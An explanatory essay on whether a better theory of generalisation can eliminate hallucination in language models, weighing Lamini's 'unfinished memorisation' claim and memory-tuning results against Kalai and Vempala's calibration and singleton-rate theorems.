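# Can a better theory of generalisation eliminate hallucination in language models?

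## What hallucination and generalisation mean, and what eliminating hallucination would require

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. These models sometimes produce plausible, confidently stated falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know".

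Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether a better account of how models learn could stop it. Part of the disagreement is over what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. The term later came to cover false statements about the world. These definitions can conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true, but it counts as a hallucination under the summarisation definition because the passage does not support it.

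The argument over generalisation mostly concerns short factual questions with one right answer, so this problem largely goes away, but the word "eliminate" is still a problem.

### How a language model learns

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. This is next-token prediction: after "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

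p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

To write an answer, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training loss measures how poorly a model predicts its training text. It is the average, over that text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct next token. If the correct token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.1. The loss is about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 at 0.01, and zero at 1.

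If the model is asked for a stranger's birthday and has no information about it, the best it can do by this measure is to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, for a loss of about 5.9 if the whole date counts as one token. The system then draws one of those dates and prints it with as little sign of doubt as when it printed "Paris".

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. From many sentences like "She was born on 4 May", it learns that a date follows "born on", whoever the person is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of research by Kalai and colleagues, points out that this text doesn't label statements as true or false. The model sees only examples of fluent language. Developers then use post-training to steer the model towards the behaviour they want. For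 example, people compare two replies to the same question, and developers adjust the model to favour the kind people prefer.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. But a calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. A model that gives each of 365 birthdays an equal chance is perfectly calibrated, and a date drawn from it is wrong 364 times in 365. Post-training can also undo calibration. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, blames this on post-training that penalises "I don't know"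 as heavily as an error.

When a model can abstain by saying "I don't know", the share of questions it answers correctly is no longer a good guide to how many it answers falsely. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model was slightly less accurate but gave about a third as many false answers.

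### Generalisation error

Nobody trains a model just to hear the training data back. The hope is that it will do well on new data too, and generalisation error measures how far that hope holds. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook on machine learning, write R_S[f] for the average loss of a model f on its training set S, and R[f] for its expected loss on a new example from the same source. The generalisation error is the gap between them:

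Δ(f) = R[f] − R_S[f]

It follows at once that R[f] = R_S[f] + Δ(f): error on new data is error on the training data plus the gap. (Some writers use "generalisation error" for R[f] itself, which is a different quantity.)

An image classifier that labels every training photograph correctly and 86% of new ones has a generalisation error of 14 percentage points. A second classifier that mislabels 40% of both the training photographs and the new ones has a generalisation error of zero, but it is a bad classifier. A small generalisation error shows that performance carries over from training data to new data, whether that performance is good or poor. A language model can likewise have about the same error on new text as on its training text and still invent birthdays in its answers to both.

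Modern neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and many of them still generalise well. The traditional worry was that a model with too many adjustable weights would memorise specific training items that no general pattern would predict, and then do badly on anything new. Textbooks draw this as a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls as models grow and then rises again.

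### The randomisation test

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, asked what could explain this. They took a standard network and a standard set of labelled images, and replaced every label with one chosen at random, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained the network exactly as they would with the correct labels.

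Most of the experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives results without regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
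|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.20% | 0.11% | 59.80% |

On CIFAR10, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly. On ImageNet, they fitted 95% of more than a million random labels, which is still remarkable, and Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the settings for the task. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. Accuracy on new images dropped to chance because the random labels contained no pattern that could carry over to them.

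The small Inception network had a generalisation error of 14.25 points when trained with true labels and 90.22 points when trained with random ones. The network, its size and the training procedure were the same in both cases, so any explanation of good generalisation that mentions only those things cannot account for the difference.

This rules out several standard explanations. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function available to a network can match random labels of +1 and −1. Networks that fit random labels perfectly score close to the maximum of 1, and at that score the theory guarantees nothing about new data. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. It does not depend on the labels, so it is the same whether they are true or random.

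The traditional picture still fails when regularisation is taken into account. The small Inception network classified 89.05% of new images correctly with two common regularisers switched on, and 85.75% with both off. The gain is useful, but most of the network's ability to generalise did not depend on them. Regularisers also do not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, Inception still fitted random labels, though AlexNet did not.

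In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels and varied that fraction. The networks fitted the whole training set every time, and error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. A single network can therefore learn whatever pattern exists and memorise the rest. This experiment bears more directly on language because ordinary text also mixes regular material, such as grammar, with irregular material, such as dates of birth.

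The experiment shows that a network's capacity cannot by itself explain why the network generalises on real labels. It does not supply the true explanation, which later theorists have pursued. It also used image classifiers, which make no statements. Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) applied the test to language models in a paper from the company Lamini, adapting the earlier paper's title to *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

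### Facts stated often, once or never

An example in OpenAI's account amounts to a randomisation test with natural labels. An algorithm trained on millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" can learn to sort new ones. If each photograph is labelled with the pet's birthday instead, no algorithm, however advanced, will do well on new pets, because a birthday is an arbitrary fact that cannot be inferred from other facts. Whether a model can learn an arbitrary fact depends on what its training data contained, so it helps to separate questions on that basis.

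Some facts, such as country capitals and Einstein's birthday, appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues observe that models seldom get them wrong. When a model does, the information was available in training, so the fault lies in how the model stored it or produced the answer.

Other facts appear exactly once in the training data, such as a date of death given in a single obituary. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is called the singleton rate, and it plays a large part in the statistical explanation of hallucination. Facts that appear once are the contested cases. A language model could in principle memorise the date, as the Inception network memorised its random labels, but the Inception network went through its training set many times. Whether a language model retains a fact from one mention depends on how developers train it.

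Some facts never appear in the training data, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Li and colleagues give the example of a randomly generated product code that occurs only in the test set. Further training on the same data cannot supply it. The system can abstain, or it can look the answer up if it has a search tool and the answer exists somewhere. If it guesses instead, it will be right only by luck.

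This sorting applies only to arbitrary facts. A model can get a sum right without having seen it before, because arithmetic has rules. Even among arbitrary facts, frequency doesn't always determine whether a model gets one right. Books and articles tend to be mentioned repeatedly, on publishers' sites, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, yet Kalai and colleagues note that invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to represent a catalogue of titles.

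### Four meanings of "eliminate"

The strictest meaning of eliminating hallucination is **no error on any possible input**. A model fails this standard if it gives one wrong answer, even to a string of symbols that nobody would ever type. Proofs that hallucination is inevitable often concern this standard. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one of them, a formal proof about computable functions, meaning functions that some program could calculate.

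A more practical standard is **an error probability close to zero on realistic inputs**. A model may fail on strange questions as long as it almost never fails on the ones people ask, so whether it meets the standard depends on what people ask. OpenAI says that some models come near 100% accuracy on simple tests and so eliminate hallucination there. On harder tests and in real use, it says, accuracy stays below 100% because some questions have no answer that the model could determine.

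A company might care only that a model makes **no error on a chosen list of facts**, such as its own product codes and prices. Li and colleagues aim for this when they write about "key facts". This standard is much easier, and an ordinary database already meets it. The interesting question is whether a language model can meet it while keeping its other abilities. Success would not show whether the model answers questions off the list correctly.

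The last standard is **no false answers, because the model abstains**. OpenAI appeals to this standard when it denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would meet it, so the standard only becomes interesting once the model must also answer most of the questions that it could get right. Even then, abstaining can mean failing a task. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is operating a web page, but whose internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. The model can avoid saying anything false by reporting that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still doesn't complete the task.

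People in this dispute are often answering different ones of these questions. "Every model must err on some input" and "a model can recite these ten thousand product codes without a mistake" sound opposed, but both may be true. Abstention adds to the confusion, because much depends on how a proof scores it. If "I don't know" counts as an error, the proof still applies to a model that abstains. If it counts as acceptable, a program that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The real disagreement is over whether a model can answer most realistic questions and almost never be wrong when it does.

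## The case that hallucination is unfinished memorisation

Li and colleagues at Lamini, a company that helped businesses adapt language models to their own data, gave the most optimistic answer. In June 2024 they argued that when a model gets a fact wrong, it is often because training stopped too soon. The training data included the fact and the model had room to store it, but the loss on it never came close to zero. On this view, training the model until it has fully learned the fact would fix the hallucination.

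Li and colleagues argued against a common belief that factual accuracy trades off against creativity, so that a model free enough to write an original essay must also be prone to inventing dates. They point out that people seem to manage both, since the same person can memorise a password and do research.

They also doubted the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. When Lamini announced its own method, it argued that RAG often gets the model close to the right answer without getting it there. The retrieved passage raises the probability of the right answer, but it also raises the probability of wrong answers that resemble it, such as a product code with one wrong character.

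### Training on random answers

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues applied the randomisation test, which Zhang and colleagues had used on image classifiers, to language models. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mistral v2, which means they trained the pretrained models further on a smaller set of examples. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. They trained one version of a model on the true answers and another on the same questions with 32 random characters in place of each answer.

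For the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Li and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions called LoRA adapters. An adapter works on one of the model's weight matrices, W. Training produces two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. In this experiment, B had 32 columns and A had 32 rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 262,000. An adapter therefore takes few resources to train, and because W is unchanged, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

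Training ran for 100 epochs, or full passes through the training data. By the end, the loss was near zero on both the true and the random answers, and the two loss curves had much the same shape. Nothing about reindeer predicts a particular random string of characters, so the model must have memorised it.

Li and colleagues had expected all this rote learning to damage the model's other answers. They report that it mostly didn't, and print six sample questions. Four of them appear here, with the answers shortened:

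| Question | Model trained on random answers | Model trained on true answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How were the victims of the Salem witch trials killed? | Hanged | Hanged | Hanged |
| Can Apple computers get viruses? | Yes | Yes, though rarely | Yes |
| How many ribs do men have, compared to women? | 2.3 to 3.4 more | 14, against 12 for women | The same number |
| Which Golden Gate Bridge tower did Dave Aguilar climb, and in what year? | The south tower, in (a random string) | The south tower, in May 1981 | The south tower, in May 1981 |

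Only the last of these questions was in the training set. Li and colleagues add that two models had about the same MMLU score even though one had 0% accuracy on a test of precise recall and the other had 100%. They conclude that generalisation error cannot distinguish models that hallucinate from those that don't, and that pretrained models have plenty of spare capacity for facts.

The second conclusion is reasonable, at least for modest numbers of facts. The first is in more trouble.

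The only data Li and colleagues present are a few sample answers and some loss curves. They do not say how many facts the models memorised or report the MMLU scores, although most of their argument depends on those scores.

The sample answers are not all encouraging. Both models got the question about ribs wrong and invented a source for the error. The model trained on random answers cited a recent study in the *Journal of Anatomy*. The model trained on true answers cited a national institute of dental research and added a false claim about teeth. It had reached near-zero loss on its training questions, but that did not help it answer this one, which was not among them.

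When asked about the bridge, the model trained on random answers reproduced the string of gibberish it had memorised. This shows that its memory worked, but a customer who asked the same question would have received a false answer given with complete confidence. Near-zero loss makes a model reproduce its training text accurately, which helps only as far as the text is true.

Li and colleagues' use of the term "generalisation" is also a problem. Generalisation error is the gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate on new data from the same source, which here is questions paired with random strings. The model makes almost no errors on the pairs it trained on, but it would get essentially every new pair wrong because it cannot guess 32 random characters. Its generalisation error is therefore close to the maximum of 100 percentage points.

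In the Lamini experiment, performance stayed roughly constant on *other* questions, which the model could mostly answer before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning can make a model forget things, and here it apparently forgot little. But retaining old abilities is not the same as generalising from the new data, and it is less surprising when the original weights never change.

A weaker version of the claim is true. A score on a general exam such as MMLU does not show whether a model has memorised a particular list of strings, but probably no one would have denied that.

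Li and colleagues also conclude that their results rule out missing data, outdated data, biased data, conflicting data, misalignment and random sampling as sufficient explanations of hallucination. The experiment did not vary any of these. It shows that a model can memorise material repeated a hundred times in training, but not why a model errs on material it was never trained on. In their own example, a product code occurs only in the test set. If a model answers anyway, missing data is enough to explain why the answer is wrong.

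### What a loss of 1.75 shows

The experiment shows that models can memorise facts. To explain why they ordinarily fail to, Li and colleagues turn to training loss.

Developers usually pretrain a model for about one epoch. That is the practice Li and colleagues associate with Chinchilla, an influential recipe for getting the lowest loss out of a given amount of computation. They put the resulting loss at about 1.75 for Llama 2, Meta's previous model, in its version with seven billion weights. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives a typical probability for the correct token:

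e^(−1.75) ≈ 0.17

More exactly, 0.17 is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens. If every correct token had a probability of 0.17, the whole text would be as probable as it is under the model's actual, uneven probabilities.

A probability of 0.17 per correct token seems very low for recalling facts. If an answer takes four tokens and the model gives each correct token that probability, the chance of drawing all four is 0.17 to the fourth power, or less than one in a thousand.

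Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with three drawings. At a high loss, the model spreads its probability fairly evenly, so the system picks a token almost at random. At a lower loss, the probability gathers on a cluster of similar tokens, so the output looks sensible but is often wrong, as in a hallucination. At zero loss, all the probability is on the correct token, so the system always picks it. They argue that one epoch is enough for creative writing, where any of several similar words will do, but not for a fact that has to be exactly right.

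The loss of 1.75 is an average over an enormous amount of ordinary text, so it does not give the loss on any particular fact. A model that is certain of the correct token 30% of the time and has a loss of 2.5 on the other 70% also averages 1.75. The 30% could include every well-known fact in the corpus.

There is good reason to expect an uneven split. Dozens of words could sensibly follow "Yesterday I went to the", so even a model that understood English perfectly would have a substantial loss there. The same model's loss after "The capital of France is" can be close to zero. Much of the average loss may therefore come from text where there was no single right answer to learn.

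The figure of 1.75 cannot be right for famous facts. If it were, a model would get a four-token birthday right less than once in a thousand attempts, but Kalai and colleagues observe that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

The argument is more plausible for facts that appear only once or twice in the training data, since one pass over the data might well leave such a fact half stored. Li and colleagues rightly propose looking at the loss on individual facts, but they do not report it for any fact that a model learned in pretraining. They also suggest that removing duplicate documents from a corpus may increase hallucination, because memorising needs repetition. They do not test this, though the result would be interesting.

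A model can answer correctly without reaching zero loss. If the system always picks the most probable token instead of sampling at random, the correct token only needs a higher probability than any other. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.5 on that token, but the system will pick it every time. Whether a given loss leads to errors therefore depends partly on how the system chooses its tokens.

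The paper's abstract describes a firmer argument, a "theoretical construction" in which simple networks hallucinate once their training loss is above a threshold. The paper contains no such theorem and gives no value for the threshold. It has the three drawings and, in an appendix, a chart comparing the loss of memory-tuned, underfitted and overfitted models. Li and colleagues call the chart "a hypothetical example".

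### The price of a hundred epochs

If one epoch leaves facts half learned, the obvious fix is longer training. Li and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of the largest Llama 3, with 400 billion weights, for 100 epochs would take about three months on 350,000 of AMD's MI300X chips, running at 45% of peak speed and drawing 350 megawatts. The electricity alone would cost $68 million. They give the total computation as 3.43 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

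These numbers do not fit together. AMD lists the chip's peak speed as about 1,307 trillion operations a second in bfloat16, a number format that developers commonly use for training. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so the stated chips would perform:

350,000 × (1.307 × 10¹⁵) × 0.45 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations

That is nearly 500 times the printed figure. At the printed figure, the job would take those chips less than five hours.

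The mistake appears to be in the operation count, not the three months. At the 9 cents per kilowatt-hour that Li and colleagues assume, 350 megawatts for 90 days does cost $68 million. A common rule of thumb also suggests that the operation count is wrong. It allows six operations per weight for each token of training, and the Chinchilla recipe calls for roughly 20 tokens per weight, so 400 billion weights and 100 epochs would take about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations. A number of that size is the better one for comparing the proposal with real training runs.

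The factor of 100 is a guess. It comes from fine-tuning adapters on a set of short questions and answers, and the paper doesn't show that facts scattered through trillions of tokens of web text would need the same number of passes. Training for a hundred epochs would also make the model memorise the web's many errors.

### Memory tuning and Lamini-1

Li and colleagues offer a practical proposal called memory tuning, in which the developer picks out the facts that matter and trains the model to near-zero loss on those alone. On everything else, the model keeps the ordinary loss of one that generalises well. Lamini told customers that the method aims for zero error on the chosen facts and average error on the rest.

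A single adapter has limited room, so the company designed a system called Lamini-1 that has about a million of them. Each is a memory expert, a small set of added weights that holds particular facts. The rest of the system consists of a pretrained language model, which serves as the backbone, and a selector that decides which experts to use for a given question. According to *Getting the Facts Right*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the backbone was the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. Training works like this:

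1. Developers first train the selector, for example during one epoch of ordinary training. Every expert has an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as its address. The selector turns the question into an embedding too, and looks for the experts that match it best.
2. For each question in the training set, the selector picks a small group of experts, such as 32 out of the million.
3. The developers freeze the backbone and the selector, so that further training cannot change either one. From then on, the same question always leads to the same experts.
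4. They train the chosen experts on the answer, adjusting the weights a little at a time, until the loss is low enough that the model has memorised it.

When a user later asks the question, the selector finds the same experts, and the system combines them with the backbone to produce the answer.

Freezing the selector is important because otherwise the system could store a fact in one group of experts and later search for it in another. But a frozen selector can still send two different facts to the same expert. Lamini released a version of the model with about one million experts, trained on more than one million random facts. If each fact uses 32 experts, the average expert has to serve at least roughly 32 facts, and training has to find weights that suit all of them at once.

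Lamini reports that it managed this, with near-zero training loss on the random facts. This is some evidence that the design can store many facts, but it doesn't show that the design stops hallucination. The released model was not built to test that, and Lamini warned users that it was "not loaded with facts from a real application."

The obvious test would be to ask Lamini-1 for a product code it had never seen, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The selector would still choose 32 experts, presumably ones that hold the codes of similar products, and the system might then give one of those codes with full confidence. Li and colleagues describe no way for the system to detect that none of its stored facts fits the question. They also report no test in which a user words a stored question differently.

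It is also unclear how much computation the design saves. Lamini-1 needed roughly 100 epochs, about as many as ordinary fine-tuning, so the saving comes from updating only the selected experts at each step. Li and colleagues say that the computation needed to memorise a fact therefore no longer depends on the total number of weights. This can't be quite right, since the frozen backbone still has to process every question in every epoch. As *Getting the Facts Right* points out, they don't report how much computation it takes to fine-tune the same Llama model on the same data in the usual way. (The summary discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, had invested in Lamini.) Li and colleagues also claim a new state of the art in factual recall after one hour of training on eight chips, but they include no comparison with any other system.

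### One customer and 19 questions

The best-known figure for memory tuning comes from the marketing of Lamini, which sells it. The company announced that it had cut hallucinations from 50% to 5% for an unnamed Fortune 500 customer. The claim is unverified, but Lamini did publish a fairly detailed account of the work.

The customer wanted its analysts to get answers from a database by asking questions in plain English. One language model would translate each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a second would turn the results into a reply. The first model kept inventing columns that the database didn't have, or writing queries that ran without errors but returned the wrong results. When asked for April's costs, for instance, it put the month in the wrong format and got an empty result.

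According to Lamini's *How a Fortune 500 slashed hallucinations to create 94.7% accurate LLM agents*, the test had 19 questions about a single table. The system got five right (26%) before tuning. After several rounds of memory tuning it scored 94.7%, which must be 18 out of 19.

The 50% in the drop "from 50% to 5%" is the lowest error rate the customer's own teams had reached earlier, using RAG and careful prompting. The error rate on this test began at 74%, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison. The company does not say what questions those teams used, and 50% cannot be an exact score on this test's 19 questions.

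Nineteen questions is a small test. Even if they had been a random sample of what analysts ask, a score of 18 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%. In fact, the customer had chosen them by looking for the easiest questions that the system still got wrong.

The bigger problem is that Lamini used the same 19 questions to guide the training. Its staff had language models generate about 1,000 practice pairs of questions and queries, and advised showing those models relevant test examples so that the pairs would resemble the test. After each round of training, they checked which test questions the system still missed, changed the practice pairs accordingly, and trained again. The resulting score shows that the system can learn those 19 questions and others very like them, but it is not much of a guide to how the system would do on new ones.

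It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from memory tuning. In an early round, only 30% of the generated queries were valid SQL, and those were the easy ones. The staff then improved the training data by changing how they described the database to the model that wrote the queries. Ordinary fine-tuning on the improved data might have done just as well, but the company doesn't report that comparison.

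Lamini gave two other figures from customers. One system sorted thousands of documents into 900 categories with 100% accuracy, and another recommended products from a list of 50,000 with 88% accuracy. The second score is respectable for a recommendation system, but the model was still wrong 12% of the time. Both figures are hard to interpret without the test questions.

Li and colleagues make a more cautious claim in one part of their paper than their title suggests. Discussing proofs that hallucination is inevitable, they call their own result "more modest" and say that extra training removes specific, targeted hallucinations. Their experiments give some support to the idea that a model can make no errors on a chosen list of facts, but not to the broader claim that hallucination in general is a failure to finish memorising.

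### What became of the paper and the company

The paper was withdrawn in September 2025 from arXiv, the public server that hosted it. No public explanation is known, so the withdrawal alone is not evidence for or against the results.

Both of Lamini's founders had left by then. Gregory Diamos, who co-wrote the paper, left in 2024, according to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*. By April 2025 he was presenting a separate open-source system for training and running language models, which TensorWave's *ScalarLM* (2025) describes. In June 2025 the chipmaker AMD, whose venture arm had invested in Lamini, hired the other founder, Sharon Zhou, and several employees. AMD told CRN that it had hired the team but had not bought the company. Neither AMD nor Zhou said what would happen to Lamini.

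Lamini did offer memory tuning as a product, which it described as a "research capability". In its user documentation, *Memory Tuning*, the company advertised the method as scaling to more than 100,000 facts, suggested settings for 10,000, and asked customers with more than 500 data points to get in touch for support. In the paper, Li and colleagues had calculated that an eight-billion-weight model with two billion added weights could recall at least a billion facts precisely. They based this on the number of weights, which helps to estimate how much a network could store in principle but doesn't show how much it can learn through training.

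## The case that ordinary learning theory already explains it

Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech think existing learning theory explains hallucination well enough, whereas Li and colleagues thought it called for a new account of generalisation. Kalai and Vempala think a model invents a stranger's birthday because nothing in its training data indicates the date, and because pretraining teaches it to produce birthdays about as often as people write them.

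*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. But any that the model makes up will almost certainly be false. Pretraining optimises only for predicting text well, which is a different goal from producing true statements.

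Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Their proof left out prompts and the option to say "I don't know", both of which matter in practice. Kalai and colleagues added both in a longer paper, released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They also extended the argument from arbitrary facts to errors in general.

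### Producing valid answers is harder than recognising them

You could train a program to mark statements as valid or false by giving it labelled examples, half of them valid and half falsehoods picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call this the "is-it-valid" problem. It is ordinary binary classification, like sorting photographs into cats and dogs, and researchers have studied the causes of error in it for decades.

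A language model can do this job without any further training. You look up the probability that it gives to a statement, and mark the statement valid if the probability is above some threshold. A model that rarely produces falsehoods gives them little probability, so it should be good at the marking. Turning this around, if the marking is hard, then avoiding falsehoods is hard too. Their Theorem 1 makes this exact:

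err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols are as follows.

- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, and E is the set of plausible statements that are false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which gives no probability to anything in E. The model's own distribution is p̂.
- err is p̂(E), the probability that a statement drawn from the model is false.
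- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model marks wrongly when the threshold is 1/|E|. Half of the statements in this test come from p, and half are falsehoods picked uniformly at random.
- δ measures miscalibration. If T is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. It is zero when the model produces statements from T exactly as often as the training text contains them.

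The proof splits the statements at the threshold. Every marking error above it is a falsehood that the model produces with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each of these falsehoods makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the marking test, so above the threshold, the model's rate of falsehoods is at least twice its rate of marking errors.

Below the threshold, the marking errors are valid statements to which the model gives a low probability. Let B be the set of all statements below the threshold. Valid statements make up half of the test, so twice the rate of marking errors here is p(B), the share of training text that falls in B. The model's probability for B is within δ of p(B). Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest must be falsehoods, so their rate is at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|.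 Adding the bounds for statements above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

A single unknown birthday shows the theorem at work. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date as false. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the test, err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero:

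err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.99725

The model's true error is 364/365, or about 0.99726, so the bound is almost exact.

The theorem applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, however it generates that text, and neither the theorem nor its proof mentions neural networks or next-token prediction. People often blame hallucination on models writing one word at a time, because the early words of a sentence can leave no accurate way to finish it. OpenAI's preprint notes that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

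On its own, though, Theorem 1 only converts one kind of error into another. To show that a model must hallucinate, you also need a reason to think the marking is hard.

### Counting the facts that the training data left out

Ordinary learning theory explains well why language models hallucinate about arbitrary facts. The argument starts with a large set of questions, each with one right answer picked at random from a list, independently of the others. The training data consists of N examples, each pairing a question with its right answer or "I don't know". Some questions are never answered in the training data.

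Kalai and colleagues handle these by treating answers missing from the training data as if chance picked them after training. This doesn't change the mathematics, because the trained model cannot depend on answers it never saw. Marking each possible answer valid or false is then no better than tossing a coin. A model that marks all 365 dates false gets the right one wrong, a model that marks them all valid gets the other 364 wrong, and any mixture of the two also averages an error of one half. Theorem 1 doubles this error, so the rate of false answers is at least about as large as the probability that a new example answers a question that the training data never answered.

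Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate that probability, even though it concerns things nobody has seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the share of examples in the sample that occur exactly once.

To see why this works, suppose you have collected 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear in no other notice. If you pick one notice at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not mention the person it is about. The next notice to arrive stands in much the same relation to the 1,000 you already have, so it has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

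Putting these steps together gives Theorem 3. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, which excludes "I don't know" from the count of facts that appear once. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, so min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. As before, δ is miscalibration, now with a threshold of 1/min|E_c|.

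Suppose the singleton rate is 0.2 and miscalibration is 0.02. The bound then depends heavily on the number of examples:

| Training examples (N) | Subtracted for wrong answers | Subtracted for sampling | Subtracted for miscalibration | Lower bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | 0.02 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

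The bound rises with N because a larger sample makes the estimate more certain, not because it makes the model worse. With a hundred thousand examples, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Theorem 3 has a second half, which shows that the first half cannot be much improved. There is a training method that produces a perfectly calibrated model for which, again with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

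With a singleton rate of 0.2 and a billion examples, the upper bound is just under 0.2. The lower bound for the same calibrated model is about 0.19, so the best achievable error lies within a narrow range.

The model memorises every answer in the training data and outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the training text. When it answers a question whose answer isn't in the training data, it picks an answer uniformly at random. This is a problem for Li and colleagues' view, because the model has memorised every fact it was shown and still gives false answers about 20% of the time.

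It also shows that the model gets the singletons right, since it has memorised them. They serve only to estimate how many other facts the training data left out. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, which is easy to misread as meaning that the models get those same facts wrong.

The gloss is also imprecise because the singleton rate is a share of examples, not of facts. If 80 of a hundred notices concern one celebrity and the other 20 each concern a different person, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 birthdays appear only once. The theorem's error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up, so questions about the celebrity dominate it.

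The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real corpus, and the true figure is hard to determine. Kalai and Vempala suggest that collecting more text may not lower it much. In many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

A model cannot reliably give a birthday it has never seen, but calibration makes it guess anyway. You can estimate how often it will guess wrong by counting the birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data.

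### Facts that appear often and still go wrong

If every fact of some kind appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and Theorem 3 guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore cannot explain invented citations, since most publications appear in several places.

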